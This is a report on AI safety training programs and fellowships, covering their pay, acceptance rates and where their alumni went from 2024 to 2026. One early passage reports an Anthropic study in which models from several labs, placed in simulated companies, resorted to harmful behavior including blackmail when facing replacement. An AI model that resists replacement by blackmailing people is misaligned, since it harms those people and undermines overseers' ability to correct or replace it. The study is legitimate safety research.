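# AI safety training programs and where their graduates went, 2024–2026

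## What the training programs are and how people move through them

AI safety training programs prepare people to work on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Some are taught courses. Others are research fellowships, which fund people, usually for three to six months, to carry out a research project under a mentor. Most programs admit people in cohorts that go through the program together. The programs grew quickly in number and size between 2024 and 2026, and their graduates now work at AI companies, nonprofits and universities, and in government.

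The work includes both technical research and policy. Technical researchers try to make AI systems follow human intentions, understand what goes on inside neural networks (interpretability), and test models for dangerous behavior. People in AI governance study and draft the rules under which companies and states develop AI. SPAR, a part-time research program, also supports projects on preventing the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), on biological attacks that AI might enable, and on AI's economic effects. In one technical project, fellows at Anthropic, a frontier lab (one of the companies that build the most capable general AI models), placed 16 models in simulated companies where the models could send emails and read sensitive information. Anthropic reports that models from several labs resorted to harmful behavior, including blackmail, when they faced replacement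 or a conflict of goals.

In most research fields, newcomers enter through a doctorate. In AI safety, short programs have taken over much of that role, largely because of who wants to enter. When Anthropic announced its fellowship at the end of 2024, it described many talented researchers and engineers as "unsure how to pivot into the field" and aimed the program at mid-career technical professionals. Such people already have many of the skills but lack a first supervised project in the new subject, and a degree is a slow way to get one. Sixteen participants at MATS, a nonprofit that runs one of the best-known fellowships, described similar problems in a 2024 survey. Most worried that they had too little engineering or research experience for the jobs they wanted, and a few hesitated to commit three or four years to a PhD.

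Several programs keep their formal entry requirements low. Anthropic does not require a PhD, a machine learning background or publications, and MATS looks for talent that "traditional pipelines might overlook". The call for GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* sets no strict degree requirements. But these are recruitment pages, and a program that doesn't require degrees can still admit mostly people who have them. GovAI expects that its most promising applicants will typically have relevant graduate study, research experience or professional experience. A short program also doesn't always replace a doctorate. Of 18 MATS participants who answered a follow-up in late 2024, 22% were pursuing a PhD.

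### Four types of program

An upskilling program is a taught course in technical skills. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, runs one at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), an office that houses several safety organizations. ARENA requires Python and some linear algebra, calculus and probability, and selects about 30 people through a form, a coding assessment and an interview. Participants spend most early days programming in pairs on set exercises, supervised by teaching assistants. An optional first week covers the basics of neural networks. The next three weeks cover transformers (the architecture behind current language models) and interpretability, then reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and finally methods for evaluating models. In the last week, each participant does a small capstone project, often a replication of a published paper.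 ML4Good runs shorter camps, which are free, last about nine days and take about 20 people.

MATS is a research fellowship run independently of the frontier labs, though many of its mentors work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Others work at nonprofits such as Redwood Research. Applicants first choose broad tracks, from empirical research to biosecurity. Those who advance then apply to "streams", each led by one or more mentors around a research agenda. Mentors rank applicants, applicants rank streams, and a matching process produces a single offer. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* compares this to applying to PhD supervisors. Fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, and most also meet weekly with a research manager, who follows the project's progress and helps when it stalls. Fellows traditionally submit a research plan midway and present their results at a closing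 symposium. At LASR Labs in London, small teams instead take one project from conception to publication in 13 weeks, according to Larkin's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026).

The Anthropic Fellows Program is the main example of a company-run fellowship, one that a frontier lab funds and mentors. Anthropic's researchers pitch project ideas, and fellows choose among them and shape the project with their mentor. Fellows are not employees, and they aim to produce public work, typically a paper. For the May and July 2026 cohorts, Constellation, which also runs the shared workspace in Berkeley, handled applications and interviews. The program launched with 10 to 15 places and lasted six months; it now lasts four. *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* (Rumage, 2026) reported that by June 2026 it had five workstreams: AI safety, AI security, machine learning systems, reinforcement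 learning, and economics, society and policy. A count of all Anthropic fellows therefore now includes some people who are not training for safety research.

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) offers a policy fellowship. Each fellow on its Research Track has a supervisor from GovAI's staff or network and spends two weeks surveying the field before choosing a topic. Fellows may produce a report, white paper, journal article or op-ed. A parallel Applied Track is for people who do not want to be researchers. According to GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track*, GovAI and partners such as the UK's AI Security Institute propose the projects, and past fellows have organized event series, written policy memos and designed a training program for policymakers.

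The terms of the four programs differ most in pay. In the table, "compute" means computing resources for experiments.

| Program and run | Length | Place | Pay | Other support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA, October 2026 | 5 weeks, the first optional | London | None | Housing, food, travel, visa costs |
| MATS, Winter 2027 | 12 weeks | Berkeley or London | $1,600 a week ($19,200 in all) | Housing, travel, weekday lunch and dinner, compute |
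| Anthropic Fellows, May and July 2026 | 4 months | Berkeley or London; remote within the US, UK or Canada | $3,850 a week | About $15,000 a month for compute |
| GovAI, Winter 2027 | 3 months | London | £12,000 in all | Travel support, weekday lunch |

Anthropic pays more than twice as much cash as MATS, though MATS also houses its fellows. Both rates have been rising. MATS offered $15,000 for the 12 weeks of its Summer 2026 program, or $1,250 a week, and its Winter 2027 stipend is 28% higher. A job-board copy of a later Anthropic posting lists $4,615 a week for the economics and policy stream that starts in January 2027. GovAI's £12,000 is about £1,000 a week, and its parallel fellowship in Washington pays $21,000 for the same three months, according to GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027*.

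Immigration rules also affect which programs applicants can join. Anthropic does not sponsor visas for fellows and requires work authorization in the US, the UK or Canada. GovAI sponsors visas in London but not in Washington. MATS provides J-1 visas, an American category for exchange visitors, and says that roughly half of its fellows are international. A strong applicant from India, for example, may be eligible for MATS or GovAI's London office but not for Anthropic's program, which pays more.

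### From a first course to a job

A software engineer who wants to work on AI risk usually starts with an introductory course. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety*, for example, is free and takes 30 hours, spread over six days or six weeks. BlueDot's courses run online and pair reading with a two-hour discussion for about eight people, led by a BlueDot facilitator. Someone more interested in policy might instead take BlueDot's 25-hour *AGI Strategy* course, on where AI development is heading and what could steer it.

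The next step is a first research project, which the engineer can do without leaving a job. Participants in SPAR apply to projects that mentors have proposed and work remotely for 5 to 20 hours a week over three months. SPAR requires no research experience, and many of its participants have none. The program ends with an online Demo Day, where participants present their work to researchers from organizations that include MATS and so meet the people who run the next stage.

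The engineer would then take ARENA, which requires five free weeks. ARENA lists the research fellowships MATS, LASR Labs and Pivotal among its alumni's destinations. The fellowship itself would come next, followed for many by an extension of 6 to 12 months. To get an extension, a MATS fellow needs a strong project and the mentor's endorsement. MATS pays $7,680 a month during the extension and continues to fund compute.

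In the 2024 retrospective by MATS, participants said that after the ten-week main program they had only begun to build momentum and were far from publishable results. Many said the extension was often the only phase in which they produced work that outsiders could judge. An employer who looks at a fellow's record may therefore be seeing mostly work from the extension.

Completing that extension does not guarantee a job. Of the 18 people who answered the follow-up about five months later, a third were doing independent research and 17% were unemployed. Most participants had aimed for a frontier lab, but MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to join one and succeeded, although one person took a non-safety technical job at a lab. The 18 are half of a single cohort, and they finished before the first Anthropic fellows began. Anthropic reports that over 35% of its past fellows have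 joined the company.

Some organizations have added a stage between fellowship and permanent job. GovAI offers a one-year visiting post called Research Scholar. MATS has a residency of 6 to 24 months for researchers with their own agendas, and Larkin lists its pay at $155,000 to $285,000 a year. MATS says the residency has room for up to 30 people annually.

A person who took every step from the introductory course to the end of a MATS extension would spend roughly 14 to 20 months in programs, plus the waits between them. For example, applications for the January 2027 MATS cohort closed on 6 September 2026. The whole path is still much shorter than a doctorate, but it is a long time to depend on repeated selection rounds. The uncertainties that participants reported in 2024 included whether to join MATS a second time as their best realistic option.

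Many people skip steps in the sequence. MATS doesn't require experience in AI safety, so a good machine learning researcher can apply directly. Some ARENA alumni have gone straight to engineering jobs at Apollo Research and METR, which test AI models, or at the UK's AI Security Institute. One SPAR participant was offered a safety role at Google during the program and started as it ended. The sequence is best read as a description of what each program prepares people for, not as a record of the paths most graduates took.

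### The position at the start of 2024

Most of these types of program already existed at the start of 2024, though the Anthropic Fellows Program did not. BlueDot Impact had taken over an established introductory course, which in early 2023 consisted of eight weeks of reading and discussion and a four-week project, according to BlueDot Impact's *Applications open for AGI Safety Fundamentals*. LASR Labs had supervised five research groups in 2023, and ARENA, SPAR and GovAI's fellowships were also running. MATS offered ten weeks and then a four-month extension, for which participants had to find their own funding, generally from two philanthropic grantmakers, the Long-Term Future Fund and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). By 2026, MATS itself arranged the stipend, housing and compute for the extension.

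### Terms for reading the figures

A placement is the job, degree or further fellowship that a graduate holds at a stated time after a program. The time matters because a graduate without work in the first month may have a job by the sixth. Counting further fellowships also affects the figures. If an engineer goes from ARENA to MATS and then to a lab, ARENA can count MATS as a placement, and both programs can later count the lab job. Adding the programs' totals would then count that engineer twice.

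The acceptance rate is the number of offers divided by the number of applications. For the 2024 MATS extension, 50 people applied and 36 got in, a rate of 72%. For a large program, the rate depends on whether staff count unfinished applications. This rate is also easy to confuse with the share of a whole cohort that moves on. MATS wrote in its Summer 2026 call that about 75% of fellows continue into the extension, while its current guidance gives an acceptance rate of about 80% among those who apply. Both figures can be right, because fellows who never apply count only in the first.

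Professionalization means that a field develops standard entry routes, recognized credentials, specialized roles and career ladders. The research manager position at MATS is a specialized role, and a salaried residency after a fellowship is a step on a career ladder.

Training programs and their participants can depend on frontier labs for jobs, mentors, money, access to models or research questions, and may depend on them for some of these but not others. MATS is not part of any lab, but many of its mentors come from labs. Anthropic fellows get a stipend, a mentor and usually their research question from the company, but they work mainly with open-source models and public interfaces that outsiders can also use.

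## Cohort sizes, applications and acceptance rates, 2024–2026

Of the main independent programs, only MATS and ARENA have published enough figures to compare cohorts. Most of MATS's figures come from MATS (2026), its 10 May 2026 analysis of application data from five cohorts. ARENA writes a report after each run. Pivotal estimates its own acceptance rate at roughly 3.5% in *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?*. The rates for SPAR and for ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge, England, are hearsay from applicants. Blank cells in the table mark missing figures, and ARENA's rates are calculated from its counts.

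| Program and run | Applications | Offers | Participants | Acceptance rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, Summer 2024 | 1,184 completed | | | | Program |
| MATS, Winter 2024–25 | 878 completed | | About 80 expected | | Program |
| MATS, Summer 2025 | 1,454 completed | | About 100 | 4.3% of first-stage applicants; about 7% of completed applications | Program |
| MATS, Winter 2026 | 1,296 completed | | 120 planned | About 8% | Program; rate from an applicant |
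| MATS, Summer 2026 | 2,203 | 126 | About 120 | 5.7% | Program |
| MATS, Autumn 2026 | | | | | |
| ARENA 5.0, April–May 2025 | About 350 | 33 | 28 | 9% | Program |
| ARENA 6.0, September–October 2025 | About 280 | 31 | 27 | 11% | Program |
| ARENA 7.0, January–February 2026 | About 370 | 34 | 29 | 9% | Program |
| ARENA 8.0, May–June 2026 | 571 | 35 (30 in the summary) | 27 | 6% | Program |
| SPAR, late 2025 | | About 300 | | About 18% | MATS staff; rate from an applicant |
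| Pivotal, 2024 | | | 15 places | | Comment under Pivotal's post |
| Pivotal, 2025 | | | 38 places | About 3.5% | Program; places from the same comment |
| ERA, Winter 2026 | Over 3,000 | | 30 places | About 1% | Applicants |
| LASR Labs | | | | | |
| Astra (Constellation's fellowship) | | | | | |
| GovAI | | | | | |

### MATS: more applicants and more places

MATS accepted 33% of applicants in Summer 2022, when it first took open applications, and 4.3% in Summer 2025. Both figures come from Ryan Kidd, one of its two executive directors.

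MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* lists the number of completed applications for the sixth to the tenth cohort. The tenth ran in Summer 2026 and MATS had been running two cohorts a year, so the sixth was the Summer 2024 cohort. Each winter cohort in the series drew fewer applications than the summer before it, so it is safer to compare summers with summers and winters with winters. Completed applications rose by 23% between Summer 2024 and Summer 2025, and by 48% between Winter 2024–25 and Winter 2026.

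The number of places also grew. MATS expected to accept about 80 people for Winter 2024–25. In a fundraising appeal for the 2026 programs, Kidd wrote that MATS was supporting 100 fellows twice a year and wanted to raise the Winter and Summer 2026 cohorts to 120 each. If the winter cohort reached 120, it grew by half, about as fast as winter applications, and the acceptance rate stayed near 9%.

The summer cohort roughly met the plan, with 126 offers, but the winter cohort may have fallen short. MATS had 446 alumni at the time of Kidd's appeal and counted "over 630" researchers in August 2026, according to its residency announcement. That is an increase of about 185, while two cohorts of 120 would have added 240. But the two totals may not cover the same people, and the later one could leave out fellows who had not yet finished.

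In 2026 MATS also moved from two cohorts a year to three. The first Autumn program started on 28 September and runs for ten weeks. MATS said the change was meant to expand capacity, but it has not published the size of the new cohort, including on its program page, *Autumn 2026*. A third cohort of 120 would bring the yearly total to 360, compared with about 200 in 2025.

The Summer 2026 cohort is the only one for which the whole selection process is public. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied. A language model screened out those who clearly missed a minimum standard, which left 1,991. Language models then graded the remaining applications against criteria such as research skill and technical execution, and 804 people went on to apply to particular mentors. The mentors invited 519 of them to an interview or a work test and ranked 189. MATS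 made offers to 126 and put the other 63 on a waiting list.

The automated scoring removed about 60% of the people who had passed the first screen, and the mentors then left about three quarters of the rest unranked. MATS made offers to about 6.4% of applicants who chose the empirical research track, compared with 3.8% for policy and strategy and 2.2% for compute infrastructure. Applicants could choose several tracks, so these groups overlap and their offers add up to more than the total of 126.

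The counts in this analysis seem more reliable than the commentary on them. For example, the commentary describes a growing share of applicants whose highest degree is a bachelor's, but in the accompanying table that share falls from 44% to 35%.

### ARENA: more applicants for the same class

ARENA received about 370 applications for its 7.0 run in early 2026 and 571 for 8.0 a few months later, an increase of 54%. Twenty-nine people took part in 7.0, while 27 started 8.0 and 26 finished it. The share of applicants selected fell from 9% to 6% because more people applied.

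ARENA accepted applications for 8.0 over 13 days, compared with 19 days for 7.0, so a longer application period doesn't explain the jump. It advertised through the same fairly narrow channels, mainly the job board of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, AI safety forums and its own mailing list. ARENA also added material on AI control and alignment science to the curriculum, which may have attracted some applicants.

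The increase was a single jump, and earlier rounds show no clear trend. ARENA reported about 350 applications for its 5.0 round in early 2025 and about 280 for 6.0 that summer. The 5.0 figure is uncertain, since ARENA's report on 7.0 gives it as about 330.

ARENA's classes stayed about the same size, but it ran more of them. The two classes in 2025 had 55 participants in total. The first two in 2026 started with 56, and a third began in October. Like MATS, ARENA has expanded partly by running more often, which a table of cohort sizes doesn't show.

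A commenter on Pivotal's post guesses that acceptance rates have stayed largely constant across AI safety programs for about two years because capacity has grown with interest. The commenter cites Pivotal, which grew from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025. MATS's winter cohorts fit the guess reasonably well, judging by planned places, but ARENA's last two rounds do not. The guess probably holds for programs that were able to grow, but not for those that kept a fixed class size.

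### What counts as an application

MATS's two acceptance rates for Summer 2025, 4.3% and about 7%, describe the same cohort. Kidd's lower figure is the share accepted out of everyone who entered the first stage, and the higher one is the share out of those who completed all stages. With about 100 places, 4.3% implies some 2,300 people at the first stage, and 7% implies about 1,430 who completed all stages, close to the 1,454 completed applications MATS counted. Roughly 900 people therefore entered the process without completing it. Leaving such people out can raise a program's reported acceptance rate by more than half.

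The same problem affects the comparison with Summer 2026, when MATS had 2,203 applicants and made 126 offers, a rate of 5.7%. MATS had become harder to enter if the earlier rate was 7%, but easier if it was 4.3%.

The second comparison looks fairer. The 2,203 people counted for Summer 2026 include everyone who submitted the first stage, and only 804 of them had the chance to apply to a mentor. MATS lists all 2,203 under "completed applications", next to a Summer 2025 figure that seems to cover only people who finished every stage. If so, about as many people entered the process in 2026 as in 2025, and the apparent rise of more than 50% comes mostly from a change in what "completed" means. MATS does not define the term, so this is an inference. The evidence for a recent surge in demand is therefore stronger at ARENA than at MATS, even though MATS's numbers are far larger.

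The number of offers can also be unclear. In the summary of its 8.0 report, ARENA gives 571 applications and 30 offers, a rate of 5.3%. Later in the report, it says it selected 35 people, 8 of whom could not attend, which gives a rate of 6.1%. Thirty-five is probably correct, because subtracting the 8 leaves the 27 who started. Thirty may be the number of places, as it was for 7.0. Dividing participants by applications instead gives 4.7%.

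### One person, many applications

Acceptance rates also fall when the same people apply to more programs. Suppose that five programs have 50 places each and that 1,000 people want one. If every person applies to a single program, each program gets 200 applications and accepts 25% of them. If everyone applies to all five, each program gets 1,000 applications and accepts about 5%. There are as many candidates and places as before, and 250 people still get in. (The real rate would be slightly above 5%, because the strongest candidates would turn down some offers and the programs would have to make extra ones.)

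The blogger yeedrag, for example, applied to seven programs in one season and spent about 60 hours on the applications. SPAR, Astra and ERA made offers, while MATS and MARS (a mostly online research program) did not. LASR Labs offered a final interview, which yeedrag declined after accepting Astra's offer. The seventh program had not yet decided. All seven programs counted an application from yeedrag, who would take only one full-time place.

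Applying again takes little time once the first long form is done. The MATS application took yeedrag 22 hours, but most fellowships ask similar questions, and yeedrag advises reusing polished answers. Astra accepts the references and coding-test score an applicant has already given to MATS. ERA's whole process took 3.5 hours.

The acceptance rates yeedrag had heard were about 18% for SPAR, 8% for MATS and 1% for ERA, but ERA made yeedrag an offer and MATS didn't. One case proves little, but programs look for different people, so a program's overall rate is a poor guide to any one applicant's chances. Pivotal's post makes the same point and encourages people to apply despite low rates, which will lower the rates further if many do.

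The ERA figure is especially uncertain. A rejected applicant, commenting under ERA's call for its Winter 2026 fellowship, mentioned more than 3,000 applications for 30 places, which also comes to about 1%. Both people were repeating what they had heard, possibly from the same source, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent reports would be.

Adding up a single program's applications over several cohorts also counts repeat applicants more than once. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that about 26% of the program's Summer 2026 applicants had applied before. Mentors ranked 15.2% of the returning applicants and 6.2% of the first-timers. That gap doesn't show that reapplying helps, because people who came close the first time may be more likely to try again. Still, the acceptance rate for one round understates the chance that a persistent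 applicant will eventually get in.

Programs also duplicate each other's work in reviewing applicants. *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety* proposes that fellowships write letters of recommendation for strong candidates they have turned down, so that similar fellowships can spend less time reviewing them. The post *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, updated in September 2026, suggests that rejection letters direct people to other options. Both ideas might reduce the number of good candidates who give up after a rejection, though neither would create more places.

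For the same reasons, a falling acceptance rate is weak evidence that the people admitted are getting better. Kidd has argued that they are, citing rising mentor ratings and coding-test scores. MATS's later analysis found no rise in mentors' ratings of their fellows, which averaged between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 in all four cohorts from Summer 2024 to Winter 2026. Both claims could be true if the improvement came before 2024.

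### How many fellows finish in a year

Weronika Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows across the field will graduate from research fellowships in 2026 and says that many of these programs accept fewer than 3% of applicants.

Zurek gathered the material for the post in late April 2026. When it came out, Zurek had been in the field for four months and had taken part in Astra's field-building track. Ten people, including Kidd, commented on the draft. Zurek says the acceptance rates come from research that was "not-yet-published" but coming soon. The post gives no source for the total of 2,000 to 2,500, which probably comes from the same research. Until Zurek publishes that research, readers can't see which programs the total includes.

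The figures above allow a rough check on Zurek's numbers. MATS planned 240 places for Winter and Summer 2026. Two SPAR rounds of about 300 people each would add 600, two ERA cohorts of 30 would add 60, and Pivotal would add 38 if it kept its 2025 size. The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI) in Massachusetts offered up to 15 places in its spring fellowship. The total is about 950, or roughly 1,050 with an Autumn MATS cohort of 100, which is about half of Zurek's lower figure.

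LASR Labs, Astra, GovAI, the company-run fellowships and many smaller programs would have to supply the other half. They plausibly could, since Zurek counts 15 to 20 fellowships in governance and policy alone and guesses that several hundred people finish them each year. But it is unclear from the post whether those people are included in the larger total, which is listed under technical work.

The total depends heavily on whether it includes SPAR, which supplies more than half of the documented places but is part-time and pays no stipend. Without SPAR, there are at most about 450 documented places for 2026. The number of people who spent several months in full-time, funded research is probably well below 2,000.

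The number of new people entering the field is lower still, since some people do more than one program. ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* lists one fellow who had already completed both LASR Labs and MATS, and another who had done ARENA and MARS.

### Unfilled places

Some of these very selective programs don't fill all their places. Zurek writes that many research fellowships tend to accept fewer people than they have room for, and that at least a few governance fellowships did so despite having plenty of applicants. Zurek names no programs and gives no counts.

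If the pattern is real, it suggests that those programs are not limited by their number of places. Zurek thinks the empty places in governance may mean that few applicants meet the basic requirements. In that case, adding places would achieve little unless better-prepared people applied. But Zurek also argues that selection is unreliable, because reviewers facing thousands of applications have little time for each, and that programs probably reject promising people for fairly random reasons. If so, suitable candidates are already applying and the programs fail to spot them. Telling the two explanations apart would require tracking how narrowly rejected applicants did elsewhere.

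Withdrawals also leave places empty. ARENA selected 34 people for its 7.0 run, but nine could not come. It gave places to four people from earlier rounds and started with 29 people for 30 places. Eight of the 35 people selected for 8.0 dropped out. With 571 applications, ARENA could presumably have gone further down its list, but successful applicants get only about six weeks' notice, and late replacements get less.

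MATS has the opposite problem. In Summer 2026 its waiting list held 63 people whom at least one mentor had ranked, half as many as received offers. Kidd put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800, so places for all 63 would have cost about $2.6 million. Some mentors might not have wanted the extra fellows, since a mentor can rank five people and have time for two. But for Winter 2024–25, 87 prospective mentors asked for 223 fellows in total, almost three times as many as MATS expected to admit. MATS accepted every mentor who applied in Summer 2022 and, by Kidd's figures, 27% of those who applied for Winter 2026. It could therefore have found more mentors by lowering its standards. Its size seems to depend mainly on money and on how selective it chooses to be about mentors and fellows.

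A lack of space may be part of what limits ARENA's cohort size. Four of the 26 people who finished the 8.0 run complained that the shared London office had become too crowded for them to concentrate, and the group's housing was 40 minutes away. ARENA wants to expand soon, which would probably require more space as well as more teachers.

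## What programs' own alumni surveys report

In October 2024, MATS published a survey of alumni from its first four programs, which ran between Winter 2021–22 and Summer 2023. Seventy-two of about 157 alumni (46%) responded in early to mid 2024. The earliest participants had finished about two years before, and the latest less than a year.

### What the 72 respondents were doing

Of the 72 respondents, 49% (about 35 people) were working or interning on AI alignment or AI control. Control research is meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems even if attempts to align them with human intentions fail. Another 29% (about 21 people) were doing alignment research independently, bringing the combined share to 78%.

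The two groups were in quite different positions. Independent research can mean a funded project with a clear plan, or work done between job applications. One respondent had applied for AI safety jobs for years and found short-term grants too stressful. Another called independent research "incredibly grueling and lonesome". The 49% figure is the better measure of the share who had a job or internship in the subject.

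Some of the remaining 16 people may still have been working in AI safety. The two categories cover alignment and control, so someone who works on AI policy in the US government, as one respondent did, may fit neither. But another respondent was a postdoc working on other topics who thought about alignment only in their spare time.

The survey can't show how many alumni worked at AI companies, nonprofits or universities, because its main categories describe the subject of alumni's work, not their employer. When a reader asked for the share at AI companies, Kidd replied in *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies* that alumni on the companies' safety teams had generally chosen "alignment/control", which puts them in the same 49% as people at nonprofits. The written answers give examples but no proportions. They mention doctoral students at Oxford and Imperial College, a researcher working with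 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (an older AI safety nonprofit), and a co-founder of a for-profit safety company. One person was about to pause a PhD to join an Anthropic team that builds "model organisms", which are models deliberately given a flaw so that researchers can study it.

MATS also found that 54% of respondents had applied for a job since the program and got past the first round of interviews. Of those who gave details, 64% had accepted an offer, which is at most about 25 people, or 35% of respondents. And 39% of respondents said job recommendations would help them at their current stage, so many were probably still looking or expected to look again.

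### Alumni who work on capabilities

Capabilities research makes AI systems more powerful, so a safety program that trains people for it could increase the risks the program is trying to reduce. MATS first reported that 7% of respondents (five people) were working or interning on AI capabilities, but later corrected the figure to 1.4% (one person).

Two of the original five had not completed the program before Winter 2023–24 and so did not belong in the survey. Two others belonged in it but first answered in September 2024, after MATS had collected the data for its statistics. Including these two late respondents gives 3 of 74, or 4.1%. Kidd argued that this figure would be misleading, because several other alumni had also answered late and would be missing from the total.

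Kidd is right that either all late answers should count or none should. But counting all of them would probably not lower the figure to 1.4%. For example, if there were five other late respondents and none worked on capabilities, the share would be 3 of 79, or 3.8%. The corrected figure is accurate for the 72 people in the sample, but a figure just under 4% reflects more of what MATS knew.

Both figures are small and may even overstate how many people left safety work. Respondents could choose more than one category, and some who worked on safety teams at AI companies chose both alignment and capabilities. Nonresponse is a larger source of uncertainty, since alumni who had moved into capabilities work might be especially reluctant to tell MATS.

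### What the missing answers could change

More than half of the alumni, about 85 people, did not answer. The share of all alumni who were in alignment therefore depends on what those 85 were doing. If *q* is the share of non-respondents who were in alignment, then:

share of all alumni = 0.46 × 0.78 + 0.54 × *q*

The share is about 36% if none of the non-respondents were in alignment and about 90% if all of them were. It can't fall outside this range if respondents described their work correctly. For alumni with a job or internship in alignment or control, the range is 22% to 76%.

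Both ends of the wider range are very unlikely. The share would be 36% only if every non-respondent had left, but many people ignore surveys because they are busy. For it to be 90%, all the non-respondents would have to have stayed, even though 22% of respondents were doing something else.

The true share was probably somewhat below 78%, because alumni who leave the field have less reason to keep in touch with the program or fill in its survey. If between half and three quarters of the non-respondents were in alignment, the share of all alumni would be between 63% and 76%. People with demanding research jobs may also have less time for surveys, which would bias the result in the other direction, but this effect is probably weaker. It seems that most alumni of the first four programs, perhaps two thirds to three quarters, were still in alignment in 2024, and that a good part of them had no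 employer.

The missing answers matter even more for rare outcomes. If 10% of the non-respondents worked on capabilities, which the survey can't rule out, the share among all alumni would be about 6%, more than four times the reported figure.

### The 80% claim

MATS later wrote in its call for applicants to the Winter 2026 program that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security. They included more than 200 at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute, the policy institute RAND, Redwood Research, METR, Apollo Research and other organizations.

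The call gives no method for the 80% figure, and no explanation of it has turned up elsewhere. If it comes from a survey, alumni who didn't answer could change it as much as they could change the 78%. If MATS looked up every graduate, the figure is much more reliable. It may have done so, since Kidd wrote in reply to the question about AI companies that MATS was researching where each alumnus had ended up. Kidd added that this information was usually public and that MATS would share the results separately, but this doesn't show that the 80% came from that research.

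MATS also doesn't give the number of people behind the percentage, but it can be roughly estimated. The first four programs had about 157 alumni, at least 50 people took part in Winter 2023–24, and Kidd put the Summer 2024 cohort at 90. That makes about 300 alumni before 2025, and 80% of them is about 240. If more than 200 of those worked at organizations, fewer than 40 were independent, or at most 13% of the 300. The independent share in the 2024 survey was 29%. Either many independent researchers have found employers since then, or the two figures use different definitions. For example, MATS doesn't say whether a doctoral student or a fellow in another training program counts as working on AI safety.

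A few months later, in the call for Summer 2026, MATS wrote that about 80% of its alumni "now work directly in AI safety/security", without limiting the claim to those who graduated before 2025. The same paragraph gives a total of 446 fellows, 80% of which would be about 357 people. That total includes the Summer 2025 cohort, in which 75 of 98 researchers had only just moved into the program's own extension. MATS may have counted them as working in AI safety, or someone may have shortened the earlier sentence. The earlier claim is safer to cite because alumni from before 2025 had at least had time to leave the program.

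### The 2025 survey

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025, and 123 people answered. If it asked all of its roughly 446 alumni, the response rate was about 28%. An unsigned web page, *Where do MATS alumni go?*, analyzes 106 of the answers as part of an evaluation of the program's selection process. We found no signed MATS report on the survey.

The page has a table of employers by cohort, but its numbers can't be right. Across all cohorts, it lists 95% of respondents at an "AI safety org" and 81% at a "frontier lab", so at least 81 of the 106 people would have to work at both. It also places all 18 respondents from the extension of the Summer 2025 program at frontier labs, although that extension had barely begun.

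The text below the table gives a lower range, with 50% to more than 80% of respondents in each cohort working at an AI safety nonprofit or company. The analysis probably miscoded some answers. Until someone corrects this, the columns are not evidence of how many MATS alumni work at AI companies. According to the page, respondents were mostly engaged and successful alumni, and the results are an upper bound.

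### Exit surveys and later follow-ups

ARENA surveys its participants on the last day of the course, when they are all in the same office. All 26 people who finished the 8.0 run in June 2026 answered. Six had confirmed full-time jobs in AI safety that would start within four months, but according to ARENA, all six had received their offers before the course began. Six others were in at least one hiring process, eight were applying for jobs, five planned to apply later, and one planned to work where AI safety overlaps with biosecurity.

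ARENA calls these outcomes "an exceptional return into the AI safety talent pool". That is hard to justify from the survey, since no participant had received a confirmed job offer during the course. Two of the six people in hiring processes had found those openings through ARENA or its shared office. ARENA calls them "counterfactual placements", but they were still candidates. The course may well have helped many participants find work later, but the survey was taken on the last day and could not record this.

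Comparing two exit surveys can also mislead. After the 7.0 run in early 2026, ARENA reported no confirmed jobs among its 29 participants. Four were in hiring processes, and almost everyone else was applying or planned to. The six people with jobs in the 8.0 group had their offers before they arrived, so the increase reflects whom ARENA admitted rather than a better course or job market. Eight people in the 8.0 group came directly from AI safety work or fellowships, compared with three AI safety researchers in the 7.0 group.

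Exit surveys mostly measure plans, which can differ greatly from results, as they did in the 2024 MATS extension. Near its end, 16 participants described what they hoped to do next, and almost all wanted to join an existing organization. In a follow-up five months later, MATS found that relatively few had got exactly their first or second choice. Two people had entered or continued a PhD as planned, one had joined a safety organization, and another had co-founded a new one, Decode Research.

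Of the 18 people who answered the follow-up, 61% were working full-time on AI safety and another 22% were doing some safety-related work. Few of them had jobs at safety organizations, even though the combined share is similar to the 78% in the larger survey. The follow-up's summary lists 6% (one person) at technical safety organizations, while a later passage lists about 17% (three people) at "established orgs". The larger figure may include employers outside AI safety, but MATS doesn't explain the difference.

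The table compares the surveys with usable figures. The last column shows the lowest and highest possible share for the whole group, depending on what non-respondents were doing.

| Survey | Time after the program | Answers | Result among respondents | Possible share of the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, first four programs | Under 1 year to about 2 years | 72 of about 157 | 78% in alignment or control | 36–90% |
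| The same survey, jobs and internships only | As above | 72 of about 157 | 49% | 22–76% |
| MATS, 2024 extension | About 5 months | 18 of 36 | 61% full-time on AI safety | 31–81% |
| ARENA 7.0 | Last day | 29 of 29 | No confirmed safety jobs reported | 0% |
| ARENA 8.0 | Last day | 26 of 26 | 23% with confirmed safety jobs, all offered earlier | 23% |

The ARENA results are exact but come too early. The MATS surveys are well timed, but they miss about half of the people. A program could avoid both problems by surveying the whole group on the last day and again after six and twelve months, then looking up the public profiles of anyone who didn't reply. A separate collection of 647 career profiles from nine programs shows that people outside the programs can do part of this work.

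Even following up with every graduate would not show how many would have entered the field without the program. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, an outside evaluator's audit of 17 programs, found that none publishes a comparison group or follows up with rejected applicants.

Alumni's interest in a type of employer also doesn't show how many of them work there. For example, Kidd wrote in a comment that 87% of MATS alumni were interested in working at an AI safety institute, a government body that tests and studies advanced AI, but said only that "several" worked at the British one.

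### Lists of employers

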